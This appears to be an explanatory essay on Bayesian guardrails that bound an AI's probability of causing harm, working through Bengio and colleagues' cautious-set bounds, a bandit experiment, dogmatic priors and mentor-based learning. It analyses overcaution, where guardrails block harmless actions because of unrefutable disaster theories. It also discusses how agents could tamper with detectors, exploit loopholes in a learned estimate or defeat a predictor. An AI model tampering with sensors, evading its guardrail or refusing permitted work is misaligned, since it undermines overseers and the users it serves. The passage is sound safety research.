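The sum covers every z that is possible under τ*. The true probabilities cancel, leaving a sum of the system's own predicted probabilities, which is at most 1. So W does not rise on average, whatever the data so far. A quantity with this property is called a supermartingale.

A laboratory trial with two possible outcomes is enough to check this. If the dangerous theory is true and has a prior of 0.01, W starts at 100 and a sealed trial heats up with probability 0.5. If the trial heats up, the theory's posterior rises to about 0.092 and W falls to 10.9. If it stays cool, the posterior falls to about 0.0053 and W rises to 189.1. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected value of W after the trial is still 100.

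The proof first uses the assumption of positive prior weight in the starting value of W, which is 1/P(τ*) before any data and is finite only if P(τ*) is above zero.

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, then limits how far W is likely to climb. For any supermartingale that never goes below zero, the probability of ever reaching λ times the starting value is at most 1/λ. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a share price. If the price does not rise on average, an investor who buys one share and waits for it to multiply twentyfold has at most a 1/20 chance of success. If the chance were higher, buying and waiting would bring an expected profit.

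Setting λ to 1/δ gives Proposition 4.2, which states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of τ* never falls below δ · P(τ*), even over unlimited time. This is the second use of positive prior weight, because the lower bound would be zero if P(τ*) were zero. In the laboratory example, the prior is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so if the dangerous theory is true, its posterior has at most a 5 percent chance of ever falling below 0.0005. The most likely way for this to happen is that the first five trials all stay cool, which has a probability of about 3 percent.

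In general this floor can't be raised much. Bengio and colleagues show this with two theories that disagree only about the first observation. We can adapt their example to a laboratory whose sensor works once and then breaks. Suppose the dangerous theory is true and gives the first reading a 0.05 chance of being cool, while the benign theory says it is certain to be cool. Every later reading has a 0.5 chance of being cool under both theories. With probability 0.05 the first reading is cool, the probability of the dangerous theory drops from 0.01 to about 0.0005, and no later reading can raise it again. A guarantee for arbitrary data has to allow for this.

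### The cautious set

The floor lets the system choose a committee that probably contains the true theory. The cautious set, as Bengio and colleagues define it, uses a cutoff α between 0 and 1. The system lists its theories from the most to the least probable given the data. The nth theory in the list, τⁿ, belongs to the set if it holds at least a share α of the probability accumulated so far:

P(τⁿ | D) ≥ α · [ P(τ¹ | D) + … + P(τⁿ | D) ]

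The sum in brackets is never more than 1, so every theory with a posterior of at least α belongs to the set. If α is less than δ · P(τ*), the lower bound on the posterior of τ* is above α. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the cautious set contains τ* at every time step (Proposition 4.4). This requires τ* to have positive prior weight, because no positive α would be small enough if P(τ*) were zero.

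The harm bound follows as it did for the committee. With probability at least 1 − δ, at all times t and for all actions and contexts x,

P(harm | x, τ*, D) ≤ the largest P(harm | x, τ, D) among theories τ in the cautious set

This is Proposition 4.5. The share rule always admits at least the most probable theory, so the system always has a bound to compute. The proof would also work with a simpler rule that admits every theory with a posterior of at least α, but that rule would admit nothing if there were many theories and each had a posterior below α. The share rule also keeps the set finite, because each new member increases the accumulated probability by a factor of at least 1/(1 − α), and the total can't exceed 1. If α is 0.1 and the most probable theory has a posterior of 0.5, the set has at most seven members.

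This result is strong because it holds for all actions. As long as τ* is in the cautious set, the largest harm probability in the set is at least the true one for every action the agent could propose, so even a capable agent can't find an action whose harm the guardrail underestimates. The 1 − δ guarantee covers all actions at once, so δ doesn't grow with the number of actions the agent tries.

The following table applies both harm bounds to the laboratory, with the original priors of 0.99 and 0.01. The cautious set uses an α of 0.0004, just below the limit of 0.0005 that applies when δ is 0.05 and the dangerous theory is true.

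| Sealed trials so far | Posterior of the dangerous theory | Posterior predictive | Bound from the single theory τ̃ | Bound from the cautious set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Two, both heated | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Four, all cool | 0.0008 | 0.0017 | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| Six, all cool | 0.0002 | 0.0012 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

If the dangerous theory is true, there is about a 6 percent chance of four cool trials in a row, after which the bound from τ̃ would be wrong. This doesn't violate the guarantee for τ̃, which applies only after an unspecified number of observations. The bound from the cautious set would be wrong after six cool trials in a row, which have a probability of about 1.6 percent. The total probability of all sequences of results that would make this bound wrong is at most 5 percent.

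If the benign theory is true, six cool trials in a row have a probability of about 74 percent, and they are enough for the guardrail to allow the procedure. Evidence from safe trials can therefore remove the caution, but only if some trial distinguishes the theories. A theory that makes the same predictions as the benign one for every sealed trial would keep its prior of 0.01, stay in the cautious set, and hold the bound at 0.9 permanently.

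The bound covers the probability of harm from each action, but not from a whole sequence of actions. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues calculate that an agent taking 25 actions, each with a 0.1 chance of death, would die with a probability of about 0.93. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 could allow all 25 actions.

Someone also has to know that α is small enough. The system can't look up P(τ*) because it doesn't know which theory is true, so the designer needs a lower limit on that prior. The unsigned forum note *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that checking this for an open-ended domain amounts to checking the whole world model, which is the problem the bound was supposed to help with. This seems right for deployment in the open world, but the argument is weaker for a narrow system whose designers can list the possibilities.

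### Theories that disagree about what harm is

The cautious set has an advantage when theories disagree about what counts as harm, as the recorded-harm and actual-harm theories did earlier. If both start with enough prior weight, both stay in the set as long as the records are accurate, and the more pessimistic one sets the bound.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that a system could use this to avoid a first act of tampering. Suppose an agent proposes to disable the laboratory's gas detector. The recorded-harm theory predicts no harm because the log would be clean. The actual-harm theory is still in the set because nothing has yet gone wrong with the detector. If it counts tampering as harmful, it predicts harm, and the guardrail blocks the action.

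The protection covers the first act of tampering in particular, because successful tampering shifts the posterior towards the recorded-harm theory. The argument also assumes that the actual-harm theory has enough prior weight to be in the set and that it treats tampering as harmful. The data can't settle either assumption.

### A weaker bound and the cost of computing

To find the cautious set, the system has to estimate the posterior well, rank the theories, and work out which pass the cutoff. It then has to find the most pessimistic of these for each action. Bengio and colleagues expect approximating the set to be much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

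They also prove a bound that doesn't require ranking the hypotheses (Proposition 4.3). With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the maximum of P(τ | D) · h(τ) over all hypotheses τ, divided by δ · P(τ*). The proof again uses the floor P(τ* | D) ≥ δ · P(τ*), which implies that P(τ* | D) · h(τ*) divided by δ · P(τ*) is at least h(τ*). The maximum is at least as large as the product for τ*, so the bound follows.

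This bound is usually too loose to help, because a probability can't be above 1 and the bound often is. In the laboratory, the divisor is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. Before any trials, the largest product is 0.009, which gives a bound of 18. If cool trials then make the dangerous theory negligible, the benign theory's product of about 0.001 still gives a bound of 2.

This is also a problem for the search that Bengio proposed in February 2024, which would reject an action if any hypothesis's posterior times its harm probability exceeded a threshold. To guarantee a harm probability of at most 0.05 this way, the threshold would have to be 0.05 × 0.0005, or 0.000025. The benign theory's product alone is about forty times that, so the guardrail would block the procedure no matter how many trials stayed cool. A much higher threshold would be more practical, but then this proof would no longer show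 that the action is safe. The cautious set does better because it uses the posterior only to decide which theories to include, then uses their harm probabilities in the bound without dividing them by anything.

The search may still be useful for finding the theories that matter. Bengio suggests training a neural network to sample hypotheses from the distribution they would have if the action had caused harm. The most probable hypothesis in this distribution is τ̃, so the network would generate the most likely explanations of how the action could cause harm. He also mentions using a network to construct a proof that no hypothesis exceeds the threshold. This would be stronger evidence than a search that finds none, since the search may have missed one.

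All the proofs above use the exact posterior. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* includes among its open problems how to correct for the errors of a learned estimate and how to stop the agent that proposes actions from finding loopholes in it. The guarantee "for all actions" does not protect against such loopholes, because the network may have dropped τ* from the set even if the exact calculation would keep it. Theories may also be too large to handle whole, in which case the bound would have to use partial explanations. Bengio compares these to the cautious stories people tell themselves about what might go wrong before they do something risky.

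### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025, tested the guardrails on a bandit problem small enough to calculate the posterior exactly. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions, called arms, and receives a random reward after each choice. Here the agent has ten arms and is given a list of ten features for each, coded as zeros and ones. A hidden list v*, also of ten zeros and ones, determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that count, and each reward also includes normally distributed noise with a variance of 1.

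The experimenters draw v* uniformly from 1,024 possible hidden lists at the start of each episode, and the agent starts with a uniform prior over the same lists. From each reward, the agent learns something about v* and so about the other arms. The agent chooses arms at random but favours those with a higher expected reward under its current beliefs. Since its choices change as it learns, the data are not independent draws from one distribution.

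The bandit explodes and kills the agent if a reward exceeds a limit, which the experimenters set at the average reward of the best arm. Each time the agent chooses the best arm, the bandit therefore has a 0.5 chance of exploding. The chance is about 0.16 for an arm whose average is one point lower and about 0.02 for an arm two points lower. The agent favors arms with high average rewards, which are also the most likely to kill it. An episode lasts 25 steps unless the agent dies or the guardrail rejects all ten arms.

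The experiment compares four guardrails, each of which rejects an arm if its estimated chance of exploding is above a threshold C. One uses the true theory, which would be unavailable in practice. Another uses the posterior predictive. The other two use the harm bounds, one from the single theory τ̃ and the other from the cautious set. The averages are over 10,000 episodes.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
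|---|---|---|
| True theory (cheating) | None at small C, moderately many at C = 0.1 | The standard of comparison |
| Posterior predictive | None at small C, slightly more than cheating at larger C | Somewhat less than cheating at larger C |
| Cautious set, α close to 1 | Many, and early | Low, because the agent soon dies |
| Cautious set, middling α | Similar to the posterior predictive | Similar to the posterior predictive |
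| Cautious set, α close to 0 | Few, even at larger C | Low, because the guardrail rejects almost every arm |
| Single theory τ̃ | Similar to the cautious set with a low α | Similar to the cautious set with a low α |

Agents still die under the cheating guardrail because its threshold applies to each action separately, and small risks add up over an episode. Average rewards are whole numbers, so a threshold of 0.1 rules out the arms with a 0.5 or 0.16 chance of death and leaves those with a chance of 0.023 or less. An agent that chose an arm with a 0.023 chance of death at all 25 steps would still die in about 44 percent of episodes. The guardrail works as intended here, but the threshold is too high for 25 steps.

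The uniform prior explains much of how the cautious set behaves. At the start of an episode all 1,024 lists are equally probable, so the nth list in the ranking holds 1/n of the probability accumulated so far, and the set contains about 1/α lists. If α is 0.1, the set contains about ten lists, chosen arbitrarily because all the lists are tied, and the true list is very unlikely to be among them. As α approaches 1, the set shrinks to a single list, and the guardrail commits to one best theory.

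The theorem applies only when α is below δ/1,024, which is about 0.00005 for a δ of 0.05. When α is about 0.001 or more, the theorem guarantees nothing, because its lower bound on the frequency of success, 1 − 1,024α, is zero or negative. If the cautious set performs well at such values, that is an experimental finding and does not follow from the proof.

When α is low enough for the theorem to apply, the cautious set initially contains all 1,024 lists, and almost any arm looks dangerous under at least one of them. If the guardrail rejects all ten arms, the episode ends before the agent sees any reward, so it never gets the data that would have narrowed the set. Unlike the laboratory, the bandit has no sealed trial. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies a design in which the agent hands control to a safe mentor when the predicted value drops too low, so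 it can be cautious without stopping altogether.

Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the cautious set's bound was at least as high as the true chance of an explosion. They let an agent choose arms uniformly at random for 10,000 episodes, with no guardrail and no deaths. At large α, the bound held much more often overall than the theorem requires, but this high rate came from the safer arms. The most dangerous arm always has a 0.5 chance of exploding, and at large α its bound was usually below that.

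A guardrail that overestimates the risk of safe arms and underestimates the risk of the deadliest one is wrong where accuracy matters most. It probably underestimates that risk because the deadliest arm is by definition the one with the largest number of rewarding features, so a mistaken list of those features will tend to undercount them. When the theorem applies and τ* is in the set, the bound holds for every arm at once, including the deadliest. A success rate averaged over arms is a much weaker property and would be a poor test for a real guardrail.

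The experiment can't show what happens when the prior is wrong, because the prior contains the truth by construction. The agent gives equal prior weight to 1,024 lists, which include every possible v*, and it knows the features of the arms and the form of the noise. The experiment also draws v* from the agent's prior, which makes the posterior predictive correct on average. Across episodes, arms to which it gives a 10 percent chance of exploding do explode about 10 percent of the time. The posterior predictive does nearly as well as the cheating guardrail, but this is unsurprising under these conditions and is weak evidence that averaging is safe elsewhere. To reproduce the problem of the outvoted committee member, an experiment would have to draw v* mostly from lists to which the agent's prior gives little weight.

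## How much weight dangerous hypotheses should get

The harm bound from the cautious set holds if the cutoff α is below δ · P(τ*), where δ is the accepted failure probability and P(τ*) is the prior weight of the true theory. Some α meets this condition whenever that weight is positive. But if the weight is tiny, α must be tiny too, which lets a huge number of theories into the set. The guardrail uses the most pessimistic theory in the set, so one false theory that predicts disaster is enough to block a harmless action.

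### From prior weight to the size of the cautious set

Bengio and colleagues limit the size of the set with a single inequality. Let p be the posterior of the most probable theory. Since each further member multiplies the accumulated probability by at least 1/(1 − α), a set of N theories has a total posterior of at least p · (1/(1 − α))ᴺ⁻¹. The total can't exceed 1, which gives

N ≤ 1 + ln(1/p) / (−ln(1 − α))

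For small α, the fraction is close to ln(1/p)/α.

With a δ of 0.05 and a prior weight of 0.01, α must be below 0.0005. If the leading theory has a posterior of 0.5, ln(1/p) is 0.69, and dividing by 0.0005 gives a limit of about 1,400 theories. (The limit is slightly generous. No member has a lower posterior than the last one in the ranking, and taking this into account lowers the maximum to about 1,000.)

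Suppose the prior halves a theory's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. A theory that takes 100 bits then has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The cutoff must be below 4 × 10⁻³², and the same formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10³¹ theories. A hundred bits is only about twelve characters of ordinary text.

The last column of this table gives the number of consecutive original sealed trials in the laboratory that must stay cool before the cutoff removes the dangerous theory, which has a prior of 0.01, from the set.

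| Prior weight of τ* | α must be below | Limit on the set if the leading theory has 0.5 | Cool trials before the dangerous theory leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 1,400 | 5 |
| 0.000001 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 14 million | 20 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 4 × 10⁻³² | 2 × 10³¹ | 106 |

A real set may be much smaller than these upper limits. If data raise the posterior of the leading theory to 0.999, the limit falls to three theories in the top row but is still more than 10²⁸ in the bottom row.

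The designer doesn't know which row applies. If the designer picks α first, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − α/P(τ*). With α = 0.0005, that probability is 95 percent if the truth has a weight of 0.01 and 50 percent if it has a weight of 0.001. If the weight is 0.0005 or less, the theorem guarantees nothing. The guardrail's output looks the same in all these cases. With a prior based on description length, the designer can at least restate the assumption about the truth's weight as "the truth takes no more than L bits to describe", which is easier to debate than a bare probability, though every bit added to L doubles the limit on the set.

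### Simplicity priors and long descriptions

In the February 2024 proposal, Bengio suggests a prior proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length of a hypothesis in some language, because Occam's razor favors simpler explanations. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies the most general version, a prior over every environment that a computer program can specify. The standard weight for an environment is 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. Essentially the same prior results from feeding a computer random coin flips and weighting each environment by the probability that the flips form a program for it. A particular 100-bit program, for example, comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

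Such a prior halves a theory's probability for each extra bit needed to describe a danger. Suppose a dangerous theory of the laboratory copies the benign one and adds an exception, such as "this mixture explodes above this temperature". If the exception takes ten bits, the benign theory starts out 1,024 times as probable. The posterior predictive probability of harm, which averages over the two theories, is then about 0.002, even if the exception makes harm 90 percent likely. A guardrail that blocks procedures when this average exceeds 5 percent would block this one only if the exception took four bits or fewer, and four bits are just enough to pick one option out of sixteen.

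However, there can be up to 2ᵏ exceptions of k bits, so their combined weight doesn't have to shrink as fast as their individual weights. The posterior predictive adds these weights up, but theories enter the cautious set individually, so the cautious bound can be lower than the average. Suppose the benign theory has a posterior of 0.9, and a thousand different dangerous theories have 0.0001 each and predict harm with probability 0.9. With an α of 0.0005, none of the thousand gets into the set, and the bound is 0.001, while the average is 0.09. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires an α below 0.000005 when the true theory has a prior weight of 0.0001. A designer could guard against this by using the higher of the two estimates, which keeps the guarantee intact.

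Duplicate hypotheses cause a related problem. In Bengio and colleagues' 2026 set-up, many programs can implement the same causal model, and a system has to learn which programs are equivalent. If a thousand equivalent programs share a weight of 0.01 equally, each has a weight of 0.00001, and a cautious set that treats them as separate theories needs a cutoff a thousand times lower to include them.

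The choice of universal programming language matters as well. By an invariance theorem, switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter explain that, in sequence prediction, the choice therefore changes the number of errors only by a constant. That seems less reassuring when one of those errors could cause an explosion. For the cautious set, a constant of ten bits means lowering α by a factor of about a thousand.

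Bengio would choose a language that can refer to existing human knowledge. A known theory then needs only a short reference, much as 20 bits are enough to pick one entry from an encyclopedia of a million. A new theory needs a full description, though it can reuse known concepts. He considers this an advantage because developers could check that the system hasn't overlooked any theory that humans already have. But entirely new dangers get the least weight, and human reviewers are also likely to miss them.

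### Hypotheses the data cannot separate

Data can't shift the odds between two theories that make the same predictions, such as the recorded-harm and actual-harm theories while harm is recorded accurately. If the recorded-harm theory starts with a prior probability of 0.9 and the actual-harm theory with 0.1, the odds are still nine to one after a million accurate log entries.

A gas leak that injures someone but goes undetected can change these odds quickly. If the actual-harm theory assigned a clean log entry a probability of 0.1 and the recorded-harm theory assigned it nearly 1, one clean entry would raise the odds in favor of the recorded-harm theory from 9:1 to 90:1. After three such leaks, the actual-harm theory has a posterior of about 0.0001 and drops out of a cautious set with an α of 0.0005. This doesn't violate the theorem, because once recording fails, the recorded-harm theory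 correctly describes how the log is generated. The bound still limits the probability of a recorded incident, but no longer the probability of actual harm.

A better theory would count injuries as harm and also describe which gases the detector misses. It predicts the log as well as the recorded-harm theory does, so neither leaks nor log entries shift probability between the two, and its share depends on the prior alone. A simplicity prior gives it less probability because it needs extra bits to define injury and describe the detector's blind spot. If α is 0.0005 and the recorded-harm theory has nearly all of the remaining probability, the better theory gets into the set when it is ten bits longer than the recorded-harm theory, but stays out permanently when it is eleven bits longer.

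Some theories that no data can separate are harmless to confuse. Bengio and colleagues mention two causal models, one in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds and one in which the reverse is true. Other pairs disagree about what an action would do. Bengio points out in the 2024 proposal that even infinite observational data can fit several causal models if nobody has made the interventions that would distinguish them. For example, laboratory records might show that a valve tends to be open when the mixture is hot, either because the open valve heats the mixture or because heat opens the valve. Opening the valve by hand would settle the question, but that may be the action the guardrail has to assess.

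When theories fit the existing data equally well, the prior only determines how much weight each one keeps. It is usually better to look for data that is easy to collect and would distinguish between them, such as readings from a second detector that works on a different principle.

### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter's results show that giving dangerous theories plenty of weight can go badly wrong, even though it may seem the safe choice. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts with a prior that gives positive weight to every environment in the class described above, updates it by Bayes' rule, and chooses actions that maximise expected future reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, later rewards count for less, and the value of a policy is its expected reward rescaled to the same range.

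They prove that for any policy π that a computer could carry out, however foolish, and any small ε > 0, there is a prior that gives every environment positive weight but makes AIXI keep following π as long as the value of doing so stays above ε. They call this the dogmatic prior.

To construct the dogmatic prior, Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary universal prior, which defines a mixture ξ of environments. They then define a "hell" environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows the policy π. Once the agent deviates from π, the reward drops to 0 and stays there. The dogmatic prior gives hell a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. (Their definition allows weights to sum to less than 1.) After normalisation, hell has probability 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has probability ε/(1 + ε).

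While the agent follows π, hell and ξ predict the same observations, so these probabilities never change. If ε is 0.01, the probability of hell stays at about 99 percent. Departing from π is worth at most 0.0099, because the agent expects no reward in hell and at best a reward of 1 at every step otherwise. If π is worth 0.02, the agent will therefore keep following it, even if a perfect alternative is available.

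This prior satisfies Cromwell's rule. Every environment keeps at least ε/2 of its original weight, a loss of less than eight bits each when ε is 0.01. Realizability holds if it held under the original prior. But the agent never learns that hell is false, because it never does the one thing that would refute it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the theorem to classes of environments that don't contain the mixture ξ, by pairing each environment with its own version of hell.

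The prior doesn't have to be this extreme to deter an agent from switching to a better policy, especially when the improvement is small. Suppose the current policy is worth 0.5, and an alternative is worth 0.6 unless it leads to hell, which is worth 0. The agent keeps its current policy if it gives hell a probability above one in six. So the problem can arise even if nobody would choose the priors that Leike and Hutter study, which they describe as unlucky or adversarial choices of programming language.

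The usual remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that additions such as Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true, can alleviate the problem. Sooner or later the agent draws a hypothesis without a hell and departs from π. If hell is false, it learns that nothing terrible happens, but if some departures really are catastrophic, exploring could lead it to cause a catastrophe.

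### Overcaution in a guardrail

A guardrail based on the cautious set is easier to paralyse than AIXI. AIXI weighs the hell theory against possible rewards, so the theory needs a substantial posterior to control its behaviour. The guardrail only checks whether the theory is in the set, and a posterior of about α is enough to put it there.

Under one possible theory, every procedure outside an approved list causes a disaster. Its predictions for the approved procedures match those of the benign theory, and the guardrail blocks all the others, so no data will ever refute it. If the benign theory has nearly all the remaining probability and α is 0.0005, this theory stays in the set as long as its exception takes ten bits or fewer to describe. Lowering α to 4 × 10⁻³² to include a true 100-bit danger raises that limit to 104 bits. The main difficulty in choosing α, it seems to me, is that a cutoff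 low enough to include a complicated true danger also includes every false danger of similar length that the data can't refute.

Bengio and colleagues put this first among the open problems in their 2024 paper. They note that some simple theories may classify harmless actions as harmful and still fit an arbitrarily large dataset, and they ask whether anyone can bound how much this hampers the agent.

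Their 2026 design removes one source of overcaution. Its guardrail compares the predicted harm from answering with that from abstaining, and withholds the answer only if answering is worse by more than a threshold. A theory that predicts disaster whatever the system does therefore no longer blocks anything. The hell theory still blocks answers, because it predicts that abstaining is safe. The design also measures the excess harm in log odds, which depend on ratios. An increase in risk from one in a billion to one in a million counts about as much as an increase from 0.001 to 0.5, so the guardrail could block answers over negligible risks.

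Overcaution also has drawbacks in practice. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested guardrails that use a learned model's predictions to screen the actions of language-model agents. Relying more heavily on the predictions did not steadily improve safety. Letting them constrain the agent's actions could protect safety, but the benefit varied between models and environments, and it could reduce the number of tasks completed and require much more computation. These predictors don't compute a cautious set, so the result is only indirect evidence about the designs discussed here.

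### Learning from a mentor

No choice of prior weights can remove this difficulty entirely. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates why with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing it has seen indicates which is which. The agent may miss heaven if it avoids untried actions and may end up in hell if it tries them, so it needs information from another source.

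Bengio and colleagues suggest getting that information from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. They cite *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which describes an agent that can hand any decision to a mentor. The mentor might be a human or a policy already known to be safe.

The agent ranks its theories by posterior probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case value across those theories. To decide whether to ask for help, it samples one theory of the world and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and computes the value the modeled mentor would achieve in that world. If this exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the worst-case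 value is zero for every policy.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true theory and the mentor's actual policy each belong to a countable set in which every member has positive prior weight. They also assume that the agent's actual rewards never fall below some positive number, although the agent considers zero rewards possible. Under these assumptions, with probability one, the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's to within any margin, however small, and the probability of asking for help goes to zero.

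Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet and that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. The designers don't have to define E or even think of it. Let τ_E be a theory that copies the true theory τ* until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The theorem can be written as

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / P(τ_E)

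The mentor may still cause E, so the designers have to trust the mentor not to.

The theory τ_E is a hell theory like the one in the dogmatic prior, but here it protects against E. Until E happens, τ_E and τ* make the same predictions, so the ratio of their posteriors stays constant. By the supermartingale argument behind the harm bound, the posterior of τ* is unlikely to fall far below its prior, so the posterior of τ_E is unlikely to fall far either. If β is close enough to 1, τ_E stays among the theories the agent considers. Any policy that would immediately cause E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either finds a better policy or asks the mentor.

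If τ* has a prior weight of 0.01 and describing E takes ten more bits, the formula puts P(τ_E) at about 0.00001. To keep the failure probability at 5 percent, the agent then has to consider theories that cover about 99.99995 percent of its posterior. Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent could first watch the mentor for a long time and use the resulting posterior as its new prior, which might give τ* a large weight. But even if the weight of τ* rises almost to 1, τ_E is still about a thousand times less probable, because the agent can't observe any difference between them until E happens. The required coverage would fall only to about 99.995 percent.

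A mentor reduces overcaution by doing things the agent would be afraid to do. If the mentor departs from π and the rewards continue, that single observation refutes the hell theory. The agent also does more than imitate the mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice the reward of tails. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

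But the mentor's repertoire limits what the agent can learn. Cohen and Hutter prove that, as β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take goes to zero (if a program can check this within the limits). That is reassuring if the mentor has good reasons for avoiding an action, but it also means that a very pessimistic agent will probably never discover a useful procedure that no mentor would try.

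The performance result holds only in the limit and gives no bound on how many questions the agent asks or how long it takes to catch up with the mentor. Plaut and colleagues add that the comparison with the mentor starts from the agent's current state, so an agent already in hell would pass because the mentor could do no better from there. The safety theorem has to rule this out separately, and the β it needs depends on the prior weight of a theory nobody can identify in advance.

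Combining a mentor with the cautious-set guardrail is still only a suggestion. The mentor's demonstrations would refute theories that predict visible harm from the mentor's actions, but no number of demonstrations would refute a theory that the same actions cause unrecorded harm.

### Asking for help without a prior over worlds

In the more recent *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) keep the mentor but do without a prior. They object that Bayesian methods need a prior that contains the true model or an approximation to it, and a posterior that a computer can feasibly calculate. They instead assume that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. More precisely, if the agent copies what the mentor did in another situation, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant L times the distance between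 the two situations.

This assumption alone is not enough. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking for help at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense, there is an algorithm whose rate of asking for help goes to zero as the time horizon grows, while its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

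The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with infinitely many states and irreversible mistakes. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place, so an agent that falls into hell counts as a failure. The agent's average shortfall per step relative to the mentor goes to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks questions.

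The guarantee can take an extremely long time to become useful. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the bound on the average shortfall shrinks in proportion to the time horizon raised to the power −1/(2n + 2). When n is 10, making the bound ten times smaller requires a horizon 10²² times as long.

The assumption about similarity also partly takes the place of a prior. By most measures of distance, a mixture one degree below its ignition point is very close to a mixture one degree above it, but only the second ignites. The assumption can still hold if L is very large, but then a demonstration at one temperature provides almost no guarantee about the next.

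## When the true hypothesis is missing from the prior

Every harm bound from Bengio and colleagues depends on realizability, the assumption that the true theory τ* has positive prior weight. The usual defence of this assumption is that a prior can give positive weight to every computer program. If some program generates the data, the prior contains it, and the designer doesn't have to know which one it is.

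Bengio and colleagues (2026) explicitly require realizability, which they define as the existence of at least one correct causal model. A model is correct if conditioning the prior on it gives exactly the true distribution. In support, they point out that their models can use natural language, mathematics and code of any length. They use the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step calculation, to conclude that such a language can express every known scientific model.

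This seems right about known scientific models, but the requirement is stricter. Known models of chemistry are approximations, and a model that is slightly wrong everywhere is not correct in this sense, even if it is useful. The paper accepts that the posterior can be mistaken if the prior omits the truth. Its safety theorem would still hold in that case, but the real harm could be higher than the harm estimated from the posterior.

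A broad prior still helps prediction when the truth is missing, because a Bayesian mixture predicts nearly as well as any hypothesis it contains (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019, *Embedded Agency*). If a program has prior weight w, the mixture gives the data at least w times the probability that the program gives them, so its total log loss exceeds the program's by at most log(1/w). For a program with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, that is 100 bits, however long the data continue. But this only limits the total predictive loss. Demski and Garrabrant warn that without realizability the posterior may oscillate forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and its conclusions about hidden variables and causes may be wrong, all of which can affect a harm estimate.

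### A world that contains the system

A guardrail is part of the world it predicts, so a complete model of that world would have to include a complete model of the guardrail, which would be as big as the guardrail itself. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent can't contain a complete model of itself.

When a Bayesian system must predict another reasoner, the true hypothesis may be missing from even the broadest prior. Suppose the laboratory's AI agent can see the guardrail's prediction of whether it will open or close a valve, and always takes the action with the lower predicted probability. The guardrail gives each actual choice a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first n choices together a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. A correct theory of the agent would give those choices probability 1. If that theory had positive prior weight w, the guardrail would have to give the choices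 a probability of at least w, which is impossible once n exceeds log₂(1/w). No prior can therefore give the correct theory positive weight.

The agent is contrived, but game theorists found a similar difficulty with ordinary rational players. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes it with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to the class. In that case, if both play well, at least one of them uses a strategy that the other has ruled out. The grain-of-truth problem, which Kalai and Lehrer posed in 1993, is to find a reasonably large class that contains the best strategies for players with beliefs over that same class.

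AIXI, the idealised agent discussed earlier, has this problem too. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its own hypothesis class. An environment containing a second AIXI would therefore generally fall outside the first one's prior.

In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proposed a solution based on reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. If a definite answer would create a paradox, the oracle answers at random. In the valve example, the guardrail could then assign probability 1/2 to each choice and the agent would choose at random, so the prediction would be correct.

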